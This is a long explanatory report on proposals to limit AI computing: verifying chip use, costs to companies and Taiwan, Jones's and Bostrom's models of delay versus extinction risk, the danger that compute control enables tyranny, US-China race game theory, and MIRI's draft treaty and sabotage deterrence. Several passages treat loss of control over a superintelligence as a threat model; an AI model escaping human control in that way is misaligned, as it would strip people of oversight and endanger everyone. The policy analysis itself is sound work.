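Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes and interviews relatively simple to set up but don't know how well they would work, because that depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. Speaking up is also much riskier in some countries than in others. Americans have often exposed their government's secrets and gone on to live freely, while a Chinese engineer who did the same could endanger her whole family. Chinese officials might therefore learn more from American whistleblowers than American officials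 would from Chinese ones.

Several weak monitoring methods can work well together. Baker and colleagues count six that are largely independent: security features in the chips, network taps, physical sensors, whistleblowers, interviews and spying. If each had only a one-in-three chance of catching a violation, and they were fully independent, the six together would catch it about 91% of the time. A government that ran a secret project itself could interfere with several of them at once, so the true figure would be lower. Baker and colleagues limit their analysis to projects that use thousands of chips for months, and their conclusions don't extend to small clusters.

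### How long it would take to build

Scher and colleagues base their timetable on a 2024 CNAS report by Onni Aarne and others, which estimates that engineers would need two to five years to develop monitoring features inside chips that could withstand a government secretly trying to defeat them. Less secure versions might take months. Replacing existing chips with secure ones could then take four years, though Scher and colleagues think owners could refit the old ones in one or two years if governments already knew where they were. The whole process would therefore take three to nine years. By then, better training methods may have made the clusters that matter too small for inspectors to find reliably.

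Under MIRI's draft, inspectors would start work before the new chips are ready, using cameras, power meters and their own staff inside the data centres. If these couldn't rule out forbidden training, the operator would have to switch off the existing chips.

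## What would limits on computing cost, and who would pay?

Limits on computing could waste much of the money companies have already invested, because a company that has to switch off its AI chips still has to pay for them. The limits could also reduce income from today's AI services, delay or prevent the benefits of future AI, and require spending on enforcement. The size of each effect depends on what governments ban.

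| Cost | Ban on large training runs | Freeze on AI chip production | Dismantling factories and scrapping chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money already invested | Mostly safe, because the chips can still run models | Chip plants lose value; chips already in use may gain it | Nearly all lost |
| Income from current AI services | Continues, and developers save the cost of training | Continues, but can't grow much | Mostly ends |
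| Benefits of future AI | Delayed | Delayed, unless better methods make up for the missing chips | Delayed longest, because factories take years to rebuild |
| Enforcement | Expensive, because inspectors have to check what chips are doing | Cheaper, because few factories make the chips | Expensive at first, while governments find and buy chips |

### The money at stake

Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle planned almost $700 billion of capital spending in 2026, most of it for AI, according to CNAS. That is more than 2% of American GDP, but the figure is a plan and is unaudited. Chipmakers' sales are more certain. Nvidia had audited sales of $216 billion in the year to January 2026, and TSMC had about $122 billion in 2025, also audited. Nvidia then reported another $96 billion, unaudited, for the three months to July. These figures overlap because cloud companies pay Nvidia and Nvidia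 pays TSMC, so adding them would count much of the money twice.

The revenue of AI developers is harder to establish. CNAS put Anthropic's annualised revenue at $30 billion in April 2026, up from $9 billion four months earlier. Annualised revenue projects sales from a recent period over a whole year, so it can mislead when sales change quickly. The latest figures also come from unnamed sources. Reuters reported in August that Anthropic had passed $65 billion, and Axios reported in September that OpenAI was close to $70 billion. If both are right, their combined annualised revenue is about $135 billion, before costs.

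If governments stopped companies from building data centres, the companies would keep whatever they hadn't spent, and most of the builders could eventually find other work. The real losses would be equipment with no other use and the large profits investors were expecting. These expectations helped push Nvidia's market value past $5 trillion in October 2025, more than 20 times its annual sales. Many of its shareholders are ordinary people saving for retirement.

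A ban on training would do the least damage, since developers could keep selling their existing models. A columnist at Semafor argues that today's AI could support years of innovation and growth even if work on more advanced models stopped. He adds that this growth would require more data centres, so his argument supports a cap on training much better than a freeze on chips.

Under a freeze, Nvidia and TSMC would lose their AI sales, but companies that already owned chips could charge more for their use, so Microsoft and Google might do surprisingly well.

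### Taiwan and other users of chips

Taiwan has more to lose than any other country. TSMC's sales equal about 14% of Taiwan's GDP (though sales include the cost of imported materials and GDP doesn't), and the company makes up roughly two-fifths of the value of the Taiwanese stock market. AI processors brought in a little under a fifth of TSMC's revenue in 2025, so a ban on making them would have cost it just over $20 billion that year. Closing all the production lines that make its more advanced chips, including those for phones, would have cost around $90 billion. Many Taiwanese also believe that the world's dependence on TSMC helps to deter a Chinese attack, a protection that money couldn't replace.

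The United States would bear some of the loss, because TSMC plans to invest $165 billion in Arizona. The proposals would spare the older technology used in most car chips, but a closure that went further could hurt other industries too. In 2021 carmakers lost an estimated $210 billion because they couldn't get enough chips, and cars worth tens of thousands of dollars sat unfinished for lack of parts that cost a few dollars.

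University researchers, some of whom work on AI safety, would be among the first affected by a freeze. CNAS warns that rising prices may already push them out of the market, and Congress has approved only $30 million in fiscal 2026 for the national programme that gives them computing power.

### Compensation

American law treats taking property differently from restricting its use. A government that confiscated chips would have to pay their owners a fair price, but one that banned large training runs would probably owe much less. In *Mugler v. Kansas* (1887), the Supreme Court ruled that Kansas owed a brewer nothing after prohibition made his brewery almost worthless. Other countries are sometimes more generous. Germany agreed in 2021 to pay four energy companies about €2.4 billion for closing their nuclear plants early.

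Buying back chips would cost much more than that. At $40,000 each, the 5.9 million chips that Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2026 would cost $236 billion. Buying Nvidia itself would cost trillions, because its share price reflects the profits investors expect from future chips. Governments could reasonably pay for equipment but not for expected profits, although shareholders would then fight the plan harder.

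A promise of full compensation could also give companies less reason to stop buying chips. Governments could avoid this by paying only for chips that companies owned before a certain date. Losses in Taiwan would be harder to cover, because American taxpayers might compensate American companies, but no law obliges them to compensate Taiwanese workers. A treaty would probably need a fund for the countries that lose most.

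Inspectors would cost little compared with the planned capital spending. The IAEA's regular budget is about $500 million a year, and an agency ten times as large would cost less than 1% of that spending. New chips with built-in monitoring would add to the cost, and enforcement would also create political problems.

These costs may be small compared with the value of avoiding a catastrophe. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) notes that American policymakers value a life at about $10 million. Avoiding a 1% chance of death is therefore worth about $100,000 per person, or $34 trillion for all Americans. On that basis, writing off the $700 billion would be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of everyone dying by about 0.02 percentage points. In most of the cases he modelled, Jones found that spending at least 1% of GDP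 a year on reducing AI risk was justified, even without counting future generations.

### How much risk is faster growth worth?

Limits on computing would delay the benefits of AI, and that loss could be much larger than the financial cost. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) weighs these benefits against the risk of extinction. In its first model, each year of using advanced AI raises consumption by 10% but carries a 1% chance that everybody dies. Jones says he made up the 1% figure.

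Jones values a year of life in the United States at about six times what the average person consumes in a year. The expected loss from another year of AI is therefore 1% of 6, or 0.06, which is less than the gain of 0.10. As people get richer they have more to lose, so they should stop using AI when a year of life is worth ten times their annual consumption, because the loss then equals the gain.

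How soon that happens depends on how fast extra consumption loses value, which economists measure with a number called γ (gamma). If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's wellbeing, so people should use the AI for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a 33% chance of extinction. If γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, so they should stop after four and a half years, having accepted a risk of about 4%. If the yearly risk were 2% instead of 1%, they shouldn't start in either case.

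His second model has a single gamble at the moment people adopt AI. The table gives the highest risk of extinction worth accepting.

| γ | Growth rises from 2% to 10% a year | Consumption becomes infinite at once | Growth rises to 10% and the death rate halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

When γ is 2 or 3, even infinite wealth justifies only a small risk, because extra consumption adds less value as people get richer. In slides for a talk, Jones (2025) gives the example of a fourth flat-screen television, which we don't need. Extra years of life don't lose their value in the same way, and someone who would otherwise die of cancer may reasonably accept some risk from AI to survive. The case against delay therefore depends mainly on the medical advances AI could bring.

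Jones also points out that poor people gain more from extra consumption and so have reason to accept more risk. They would also lose more from a delay. But his models offer a choice between using AI and not using it, and he notes that it may be better to wait while researchers make it safer. Houlden's *‘The AI Dilemma’* adds the option of waiting to the model. The version corrected in 2025 found that a pause was the best choice in some cases.

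### Bostrom's case for a short delay

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. He counts only the interests of people alive today, who have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence cured ageing and kept everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect to live about another 1,400 years. Building it immediately would then give them longer lives on average than never building it, as long as the chance of extinction was below 97%. If they gained only 20 more years, the chance of extinction would have to be below 33%.

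Waiting a few years is usually better than either of those choices. Bostrom gives a formula for the wait that maximises life expectancy when safety research reduces the risk by a fixed percentage each year. These are some of the results:

| Risk if launched today | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | No wait | No wait | 7 months |
| 20% | No wait | 8 months | 2.6 years |
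| 50% | No wait | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years |

The percentages are relative, so a 10% fall lowers a 50% risk to 45%. Waiting usually achieves too little to justify the deaths in the meantime if research is very slow, and fast research makes a long wait unnecessary.

Bostrom thinks safety research will go fastest once developers have a system capable of superintelligence and can study it before releasing it widely. He therefore favours moving quickly until then and pausing briefly afterwards. Limits on chips or training would mostly cause delay before developers have such a system, when he expects delay to do less good. According to *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), researchers may learn more from stronger models, and lessons from weaker ones may go out of date, but people who wait for the stronger models have less protection from dangers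 in the meantime.

The best date for superintelligence also differs from person to person. An 85-year-old with heart disease may not live through a ten-year delay, while a healthy 20-year-old very probably will. Bostrom concludes that people who are old, ill or poor should generally want superintelligence sooner, and that giving extra weight to the worst-off shortens the best delay.

Many readers rejected the starting point of Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. The mathematician Olle Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that Bostrom leaves out future generations and most of what living people care about besides their own wellbeing. He also thinks a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anyone takes such a risk. Readers on the forum LessWrong added that AI could leave people in permanent servitude, which might be worse than death, and that longevity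 research could extend lives with much less danger.

Bostrom replied that he was working out what follows from this moral view and doesn't endorse it as the whole truth. He agreed that progress in longevity medicine would justify waiting longer. When he posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* online, he also advised readers not to fixate on the numbers, which is good advice, but the surgery comparison is easier to remember than the caveats.

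### The break-even point for a year's delay

About 60 million of the world's 8.2 billion people die each year, or 0.7%. If superintelligence would end all of those deaths, delaying it by a year would mean that 0.7% of the people now alive die who would otherwise have lived. The delay would save more of the people now alive than it lost only if it reduced the risk of extinction by more than about 0.7 percentage points.

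A ten-year delay would have to reduce the risk by about 7 percentage points. If the risk is 10 to 20%, as Hinton has suggested, ten years of work would have to remove roughly 35 to 70% of it. That would be hard, though less so if alignment is as neglected as many safety researchers believe.

The result depends most on the assumption that superintelligence would end death. If it prevented only half of all deaths, the break-even point would fall below 0.4 points. It would also fall if governments let narrower medical AI continue, as MIRI's draft would allow, because some cures would arrive anyway. But people would keep suffering from illness and poverty during a delay, and counting that suffering would raise the break-even point.

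The calculation also counts every death equally. Most people who die in a given year are old, and on ordinary lifespans they lose fewer years of life than the average person killed in an extinction would. If they lose a quarter as many, the break-even point is about 0.2 points. Bostrom would reply that a cured 85-year-old could live for centuries more, but only if superintelligence can reverse ageing.

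Counting future generations lowers the break-even point much further. About 130 million people are born each year, so extinction would prevent around 13 billion births over the next century at the present rate. Including those people reduces the break-even point to 0.3 points. If extinction would prevent a trillion future lives, it falls to 0.006 points, and almost any useful delay is worthwhile. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* traces this reasoning to Bostrom's own 2003 essay, *Astronomical Waste*.

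There are two objections to that conclusion. *The standard case for delaying AI appears to rest on non-utilitarian assumptions* challenges the assumption that human extinction would leave the future empty, since AI systems would survive us and their lives might have value too, though most people would find little comfort in that. Jones found that if AI permanently halved the death rate, giving more weight to the future raised the acceptable risk to about 90%, because every later generation would also live longer. But this assumes that nobody would ever make the same medical progress without AI, which would be true only if AI were the sole way to achieve it and people gave up AI for good. Counting future generations therefore makes the harm from withholding AI look small if the delay is temporary but very large if the ban is permanent.

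## Could control over computing be worse than the risk it addresses?

Anyone able to find and shut down dangerous AI projects anywhere in the world could also use that power against political opponents. In *Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable catastrophe*, a writer who posts as dsj argues that strict control over the world's compute might cause a disaster as lasting as the one its supporters fear. He thinks supporters often present the choice as one between a large risk of catastrophe and a harmless delay, when the delay may itself carry a serious risk.

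### How control could become permanent

Strict control over computing would need severe powers, and it would cover a resource that more and more of the economy depends on. Whoever ran it would therefore be extremely powerful and might use that power to stay in charge. dsj thinks this is especially dangerous while democracies are weakening, because politicians are more likely to get away with abusing a new power. The V-Dem Institute, a Swedish research group, estimated in 2025 that 72% of the world's people lived in autocracies, the highest share since 1978.

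He thinks a permanent dictatorship could be worse than extinction because it might involve vast suffering. He doesn't explain why it would last when so many earlier dictatorships have fallen. One possible reason is that past dictators needed soldiers, police and taxpayers to cooperate, while a government with powerful AI might need far fewer people. A halt would also hold back that technology, unless the people enforcing it exempted themselves.

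dsj suspects that strict controls would add more risk than they removed, but he gives no estimate. Considering only these two dangers, controls are worthwhile if:

fall in the chance of extinction > *w* × rise in the chance of permanent tyranny

Here *w* is how bad permanent tyranny is compared with extinction. Suppose controls lowered the chance of extinction by 5 percentage points. If tyranny were as bad as extinction (*w* = 1), the controls would be worthwhile as long as they raised the chance of tyranny by less than 5 points. If it were twice as bad (*w* = 2), the limit would be 2.5 points.

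Controls might also make tyranny less likely. Scher and colleagues accept that authoritarians could misuse parts of their draft agreement, such as the tracking of researchers. But they think the present race is more dangerous, because a company that built an aligned superintelligence might leave one to ten people with unrivalled economic and military power. This argument is in some tension with the rest of their case, because they don't expect developers to solve alignment in time, and without alignment those few people wouldn't control the superintelligence. Corporate dictatorship should most worry people who think alignment is fairly easy, and they have the least reason to want a halt.

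### Why chips are harder to police than uranium

dsj thinks nobody could control AI chips as tightly as some people propose without intruding on everyone who uses them, because the chips have countless legitimate uses. Supporters of strict controls often point out that governments already restrict uranium. dsj replies that uranium in bulk has only two main uses, bombs and electricity, so inspectors can watch the enrichment plants and reactors without monitoring everyone who uses electricity.

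He describes himself as an expert on the computing involved in training and running models, and says he played a leading role in advising the US government on chip export controls. He spent many months looking for a way to block only the most dangerous uses of chips while protecting everyone else's privacy, as Yonadav Shavit had hoped to do, and concluded that there probably wasn't one. He still accepts some export controls, as well as "know your customer" rules that would require cloud companies to check who rents their chips. His experience is relevant, but he gives no details of the search, and his failure to find a method doesn't prove that none exists.

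His argument is weaker against limits on the amount of computing. A cap on the size of a training run is somewhat like a limit on enriched uranium, and inspectors could enforce part of it with slow cables or power meters, without reading anyone's data.

Rules about what computing is used for are much more intrusive. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, considers scanning everything people type into AI models, and everything the models produce, for signs of forbidden research. Many AI companies already scan for misuse, but inspectors would need proof that the scanning covered nearly every relevant cluster. Such scanning comes close to what dsj fears, and governments would have more reason to demand it as models got better at AI research.

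### Bostrom's vulnerable world

Some thinkers have considered much more surveillance than any compute treaty would require. Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

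He imagines that anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. A government might ban nuclear physics, but students would wonder why, and some would work it out and tell their friends. Scientists abroad would discover it too. Police could confiscate glass, but pieces would lie around for years.

The remaining option is to watch everybody. In what Bostrom calls the "High-tech Panopticon", everyone wears a tag around their neck with cameras and microphones. Software scans the recordings for signs that someone is preparing an attack and alerts an officer, who can send the police. If the price fell to about $140 per person a year, the system would cost less than 1% of world GDP.

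Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technology keeps developing, the devastation of civilisation will at some point become extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from breaking the law, no institution can reliably make states cooperate when their security is at stake, and a few people would destroy civilisation even if it harmed them greatly. He defines devastation as an event at least as bad as killing 15% of the world's people or cutting world GDP by more than half for over a decade.

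He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. Nor does he say whether surveillance and global government would be good overall. He claims only that the hypothesis is a reason in their favour, which gets stronger as the hypothesis becomes more probable. Critics sometimes miss this. *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* called his plan a "one-size-fits-all antidote", and after a reader objected, its author conceded that the language was sloppy.

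Bostrom shares several of dsj's worries. He says surveillance could help despots prevent rebellion, and that a world government captured by a bad ideology might never allow anyone to try an alternative. Even a surveillance system that nobody had switched on would amount to "turnkey totalitarianism". But it would take years to build, and a dangerous discovery might give only hours or days of warning. He suggests that a careful project in calm times might even make totalitarianism less likely, if it replaced a worse project started in a panic.

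Limiting advanced AI doesn't yet require mass surveillance. Training a leading model takes thousands of chips, so governments mainly need to restrain one another and a few large companies. Bostrom proposes stronger global governance to address dangerous competition between states, and he doubts that domestic surveillance would help much. Watching individuals would matter far more if people could train a dangerous model at home.

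### Leaving household computers alone

MIRI's limit of 16 H100s per cluster would keep inspectors out of people's homes. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor household computers, and say doing so would be morally undesirable in any case.

Better training methods would make that limit harder to maintain. A top gaming card does about a fifth as much arithmetic per second as an H100, so 16 H100s are equivalent to about 80 cards. If the compute needed to train a given model fell threefold each year, one card could do the work of all 80 after about four years. If it fell 16-fold each year, this would take about 19 months. In practice it would take longer, because a gaming card has far too little memory to train a large model in the usual way.

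Krueger argues that removing advanced chips early would need little surveillance. If governments wait, he expects them to tighten control over computing as dangerous AI gets cheaper, or to panic after a disaster and perhaps bomb data centres. His plan would also leave a would-be dictator fewer chips to seize or withhold from others. But a government that had secretly kept some would gain a greater advantage as chips became scarcer.

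### Dividing the power

Another way to guard against tyranny is to prevent any single government or agency from having complete control. One proposal for "multi-sovereign" deterrence would gather most of the world's advanced computing at a few sites under an international organisation. The organisation could punish a country by cutting off its access first to the best models, then to all advanced models, and finally to ordinary computing power. A parliament could dismiss the organisation's executive, and the organisation could use advanced AI only for a few purposes, such as making AI safer.

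Member states could also stop the organisation. A minority of them, perhaps 30%, could switch off the chips remotely. The data centres would be far from cities, so that a state with missiles could destroy one as a last resort without killing many people.

These safeguards protect governments better than they protect citizens. The organisation would monitor every interaction between its AI systems and the outside world, so people might have less privacy than under a simple cap on training. If most governments wanted to oppress their own citizens, they would have no reason to use the switch. Hackers would try to get control of it. Missiles are also an alarming safeguard when several members have nuclear weapons. The proposal's author isn't sure it would do more good than harm.

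Bostrom suggests a less violent check, in which several independent bodies would have to give permission before a surveillance system could operate, and officials would see only the information they needed. He thinks this may be technically possible but doesn't say how likely it is in practice.

MIRI's draft would divide power less widely. The United States and China would be the only members of its council, so each could block the other, but no other country could block them when they agreed. Countries that refused to join would lose access to advanced AI chips.

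### Limits on research

A research ban directly restricts free inquiry by limiting which ideas people may test, publish or teach. Scher and colleagues call such restrictions "normally a bad idea" but see no alternative, partly because progress can come suddenly. They cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed for training about sevenfold, equivalent to nearly two years of progress at the usual rate.

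Scher lists 28 measures that could help enforce a ban. Some are mild, such as teaching researchers the rules or giving whistleblowers a safe way to report violations. Others would change scientists' working lives. Inspectors could oversee software that monitors researchers' work computers, undercover agents could pose as recruiters for a secret project, and officials could read papers before publication. Researchers might have to leave their phones outside secure workplaces and take polygraph tests, whose reliability for screening is unproven. Scher warns that governments could misuse these methods for political repression or to suppress legitimate research.

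American nuclear secrecy is probably the closest precedent. Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about nuclear weapon design is "born secret", meaning it is classified from the start, even if a private citizen thought of it. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government order inventors not to publish patent applications that might threaten national security. Roughly 6,000 of these orders were in force in the early 2020s.

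In 1979, the government invoked the born-secret rule to try to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. A judge blocked the article, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar details. The article's writer, Howard Morland, argued that letting a few experts declare subjects off limits protected the people who made the weapons. A ban on AI research could have the same effect, because it would be harder for outside scientists to check whether officials were right about the danger.

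Encryption is closer to AI in subject matter. In the early 1990s the United States treated strong encryption software as a weapon, so anyone who put it online might need an export licence. The mathematician Daniel Bernstein sued, and in 1996 a federal judge ruled that computer code is speech protected by the Constitution. The government relaxed its rules in 2000. An American ban on publishing AI methods would probably face a similar challenge.

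Nuclear secrecy did not end physics research, and an AI ban might also affect fairly few people. Scher thinks tens of thousands of researchers is a reasonable estimate, although a definition broad enough to include every software engineer would cover tens of millions. He guesses that making the research illegal would cut effort to 1–10% of its previous level, but calls the figure speculative. If he is right, much of the drop would come from people obeying the law and investors leaving, which would not require polygraphs or sting operations. He also ranks whistleblowing, one of the least intrusive methods, among the most useful.

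### How to recognise a dangerous design

| Design | What it covers | Who oversees it | When it ends | Who can switch off the chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft | Clusters above 16 H100s, large training runs and some research | The United States and China at first | When AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous | Operators, when the agreement requires it |
| Krueger's plan | Advanced AI chips, their factories and perhaps some specialists | Countries would check one another | No date given | Nobody, because the chips would be gone |
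| Multi-sovereign deterrence | Most advanced computing and everything its AI systems do | Member states and a parliament | No date, though states would gradually regain some control | A minority of member states |

None of these designs has a sunset clause, which would end the controls on a fixed date unless governments renewed them. Such a clause would make it harder for emergency controls to become permanent, but AI companies might prepare to race as soon as the controls expired.

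American surveillance law shows how sunset clauses and oversight can fail. Section 215 of the Patriot Act of 2001 let investigators demand records relevant to a terrorism inquiry. Congress kept renewing it past its expiry date, and the special court that supervised its use secretly allowed the government to collect the phone records of nearly all Americans. Congress ended the practice in 2015, two years after a contractor, Edward Snowden, revealed it. Scher and colleagues cite existing American surveillance as a precedent for their plan. That surveillance is good evidence that governments can carry out such monitoring, but it gives little reason to expect them to keep it within agreed limits.

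Before adopting a design, governments could look for similar weaknesses, for example by asking independent lawyers and engineers to try using it to cut off an opposition newspaper's computing. If one country's officials could do this without anyone outside their government finding out, the design would be dangerous even if its designers had good intentions.

Once the controls were in force, inspectors could publish how many people without large clusters they had investigated, and how often their overseers had refused a request. A rising number of such investigations and almost no refusals would be a bad sign. It would also matter who could change the limits, because every reduction would bring more people under inspection. The 30-day emergency power in MIRI's draft would let one official change them alone.

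## Would governments agree to limits and keep them?

A government that expects the race to superintelligence to end in disaster has a selfish reason to stop if its rivals stop too, but one that expects to win safely has a selfish reason to continue whatever its rivals do. Whether the United States and China would accept limits on computing therefore depends on how dangerous each thinks the race is and how sure each can be that the other has stopped.

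### The same race with two sets of beliefs

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) gives made-up payoffs for a race that both countries consider deadly. The last two columns below use the paper's payoffs, except that racing while the rival holds back is worth 12 instead of 2. Each figure is the payoff to the country that chooses the action on the left.

| | Deadly race, rival stops | Deadly race, rival races | Safe to win, rival stops | Safe to win, rival races |
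|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Race | 2 | 1 | 12 | 1 |

If winning looks safe, each country does better by racing, whatever its rival does. Both therefore race and get 1 each, when they could have had 10 each by both stopping. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and people who call the race inevitable usually have this case in mind. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* quotes the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner as an example. If the race looks deadly, each country does best by copying the other, so both stopping and both racing are stable. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma.

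Suppose a country in the deadly race thinks there is a probability *p* that its rival has stopped. Its expected payoff is 10*p* from stopping and 2*p* + (1 − *p*) from racing, so it should stop if *p* is above 1/9, or about 11%. Katzke and Futerman conclude that inspections could be far from perfect and still sustain an agreement. But that depends on the payoffs when only one country stops. A government might value life under a rival's superintelligence at −10 instead of 0, and racing alone at 9 instead of 2. It would still prefer a mutual halt to any other outcome, but it should stop only if *p* is above 11/12, or about 92%.

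Inspections can provide some of that confidence. If a government starts out 70% sure that its rival will comply, and its inspectors would catch 80% of cheats, then finding nothing should make it about 92% sure (0.7 / (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.2)), which is only just enough in the harder case.

Beliefs about the risk matter as much as trust. Katzke and Futerman imagine American leaders who think there is a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence they build, and a 20% chance that China will build one if they don't. If these leaders consider both outcomes equally bad, they will build it, but they wouldn't if they put the chance of losing control at 30%.

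Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint, calculate where the balance tips. In their model, a country that races and wins has a 15% chance of losing control, a figure they base on surveys of AI researchers. What matters then is how bad losing control would be compared with how good a safe win would be. For two equally matched countries, their formulas give these results:

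| Assumption | Both race if losing control is less than | Each pauses whatever the other does if it is more than |
|---|---|---|
| The winner takes everything, and a small lead usually decides who wins | 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good | 8.9 times |
| The winner takes everything, but a small lead matters less | 0.8 times | 2.2 times |
| The loser keeps 30% of the benefit, and a small lead usually decides | 0.8 times | 5.9 times |

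Between the two figures, the outcome depends on trust. Most people would say that human extinction is much more than nine times as bad as winning is good. On these numbers, a government that believed the risk was 15% should already have paused, so presumably the governments now racing don't believe it.

The weaker country may be the harder one to persuade. If the leader would win 88% of the time when both behaved alike, then in a range from about 1.4 to 3.6 the leader pauses and the weaker country races, because it sees racing as its only chance to catch up.

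In the model, a country that "pauses" can still win, only more slowly and with no risk, so its decision is closer to a choice between careful and reckless development than to a choice about a ban. Roussel and colleagues also treat each country as a single player, though they admit that an American president has to think about the next election. Two of them work at the Future of Life Institute (FLI), which campaigns for a prohibition.

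Better monitoring doesn't always make stopping easier. In *Racing to Ruin*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two rival firms, but countries could face the same problem. As Clark explains in *Import AI 468*, a firm that can quickly see whether its rival has stopped may wait and stop second. If both wait, neither stops. At moderate levels of trust, an early halt can therefore become less likely as detection gets faster, before it becomes more likely. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) also find that firms have more trouble keeping to a slower pace if they can hide new capabilities until release.

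The hope of winning may make governments more reluctant to slow down than indifference to the danger does. In a worked example of competing AI companies in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), the contest for the prize accounts for about 90% of a company's reluctance to slow down, while ignoring the harm its speed does to the others accounts for only about 6%. If countries are similar, an agreement to share the benefits of AI might achieve more than another warning about the danger.

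### How two countries could bring in the rest

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China paused too but nobody restrained other countries, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. The agreement they propose therefore begins with the United States and China and uses the two countries' control of technology to bring in everyone else.

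MIRI argues that this coalition could succeed without every country. If it included the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, it would control the machines, factories and memory needed for advanced chips. A country outside the coalition would have only the chips it already owned, which would gradually break or become obsolete. It couldn't rent computing power from members either, because inspectors would check how members' chips were used.

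Countries that joined would get access to the coalition's data centres for permitted work, and poorer members would get help with the cost of monitoring. Those that refused would face trade restrictions and a ban on selling their AI services to members. The coalition would also try to keep researchers from moving to those countries. Members' citizens could not fund, teach or carry out banned research anywhere, and might face arrest for doing it abroad. Former AI researchers could get paid jobs in safer fields, as Soviet weapons scientists did through an international centre founded in 1994.

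The argument is convincing for chips, since even China can't yet replace its foreign suppliers, but less so for research. MIRI concedes that better methods could eventually let a country with few chips cancel out the coalition's advantage in computing, but expects this to take many years. The highest estimates of algorithmic progress suggest a much shorter time, although they come from developers who had plenty of chips for experiments.

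Taiwan is a diplomatic problem, because it makes most of the chips and China claims it as a province. Scher and colleagues suggest copying the arrangement for Taiwan's nuclear plants. Taiwan isn't a party to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it lets international inspectors in under an agreement with their agency and the United States.

### From sanctions to air strikes

The draft would let members use force if pressure failed. Any member with "credible evidence" that somebody was trying to build superintelligence could take what the draft calls protective actions. Except in an emergency, the member would first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. It could then sabotage the project with a cyberattack, seize the chips or bomb the data centre. It would have to announce its reasons and the conditions under which it would stop, and it could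 not annex territory or use the attack to overthrow a government. Other members would promise not to retaliate.

The country under attack might not have made such a promise. If Russia stayed outside the agreement and the United States bombed a Russian data centre, Russia could treat the strike as an act of war, and it has thousands of nuclear weapons. Scher and colleagues appeal to the right of self-defence in the UN Charter. But the Charter refers to self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and many lawyers would deny that training an AI model is an armed attack.

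The agreement also has weak protection against mistakes. A member can attack without the council's permission. The council reviews the attack afterwards, but it decides by consensus, so the United States or China could probably block a finding against itself. A cluster of 1,000 H100s could reach the training cap in 12 days, whereas sanctions usually take months or years to work, so the coalition might have to choose between bombing a site on uncertain evidence and letting the training finish.

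Scher and colleagues reply that clearly threatening an attack makes one less likely to be needed, and that an uncontrolled superintelligence would be worse than a limited strike. Their reply depends on other governments believing that the threat is serious and that uncontrolled superintelligence is dangerous.

MIRI cites North Korea and Iran as examples of how the world can deal with such countries. North Korea built the bomb despite severe sanctions. Iran's programme survived the Stuxnet cyberattack, which destroyed many of its centrifuges around 2010. Israel and the United States did a lot of damage when they bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, but Iran then suspended cooperation with inspectors, who could no longer confirm where its enriched uranium was.

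### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) think rivals could restrain one another without such a treaty. Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI. In their paper *Superintelligence Strategy*, they predict that a great power would sabotage a rival's AI project before letting that rival gain permanent dominance through it. They call this standoff mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

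Sabotage could begin with spying and secret interference in training runs. If that failed, a country could openly launch cyberattacks on data centres or their power supplies, and finally attack them with missiles. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to agree in advance on which projects would provoke an attack, and to build data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people. They prefer this to a voluntary moratorium because they doubt states would keep a promise nobody could reliably check.

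Critics of plans to deter AI projects by threatening sabotage doubt that states could identify which projects to sabotage. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that governments would find it harder to follow a rival's progress than the plan assumes. A breakthrough in training methods, unlike a missile launch, might leave no visible sign. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* adds that nobody has defined which AI project would justify an attack. Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* points out that a victim might not know who had sabotaged it, or might be unable to retaliate.

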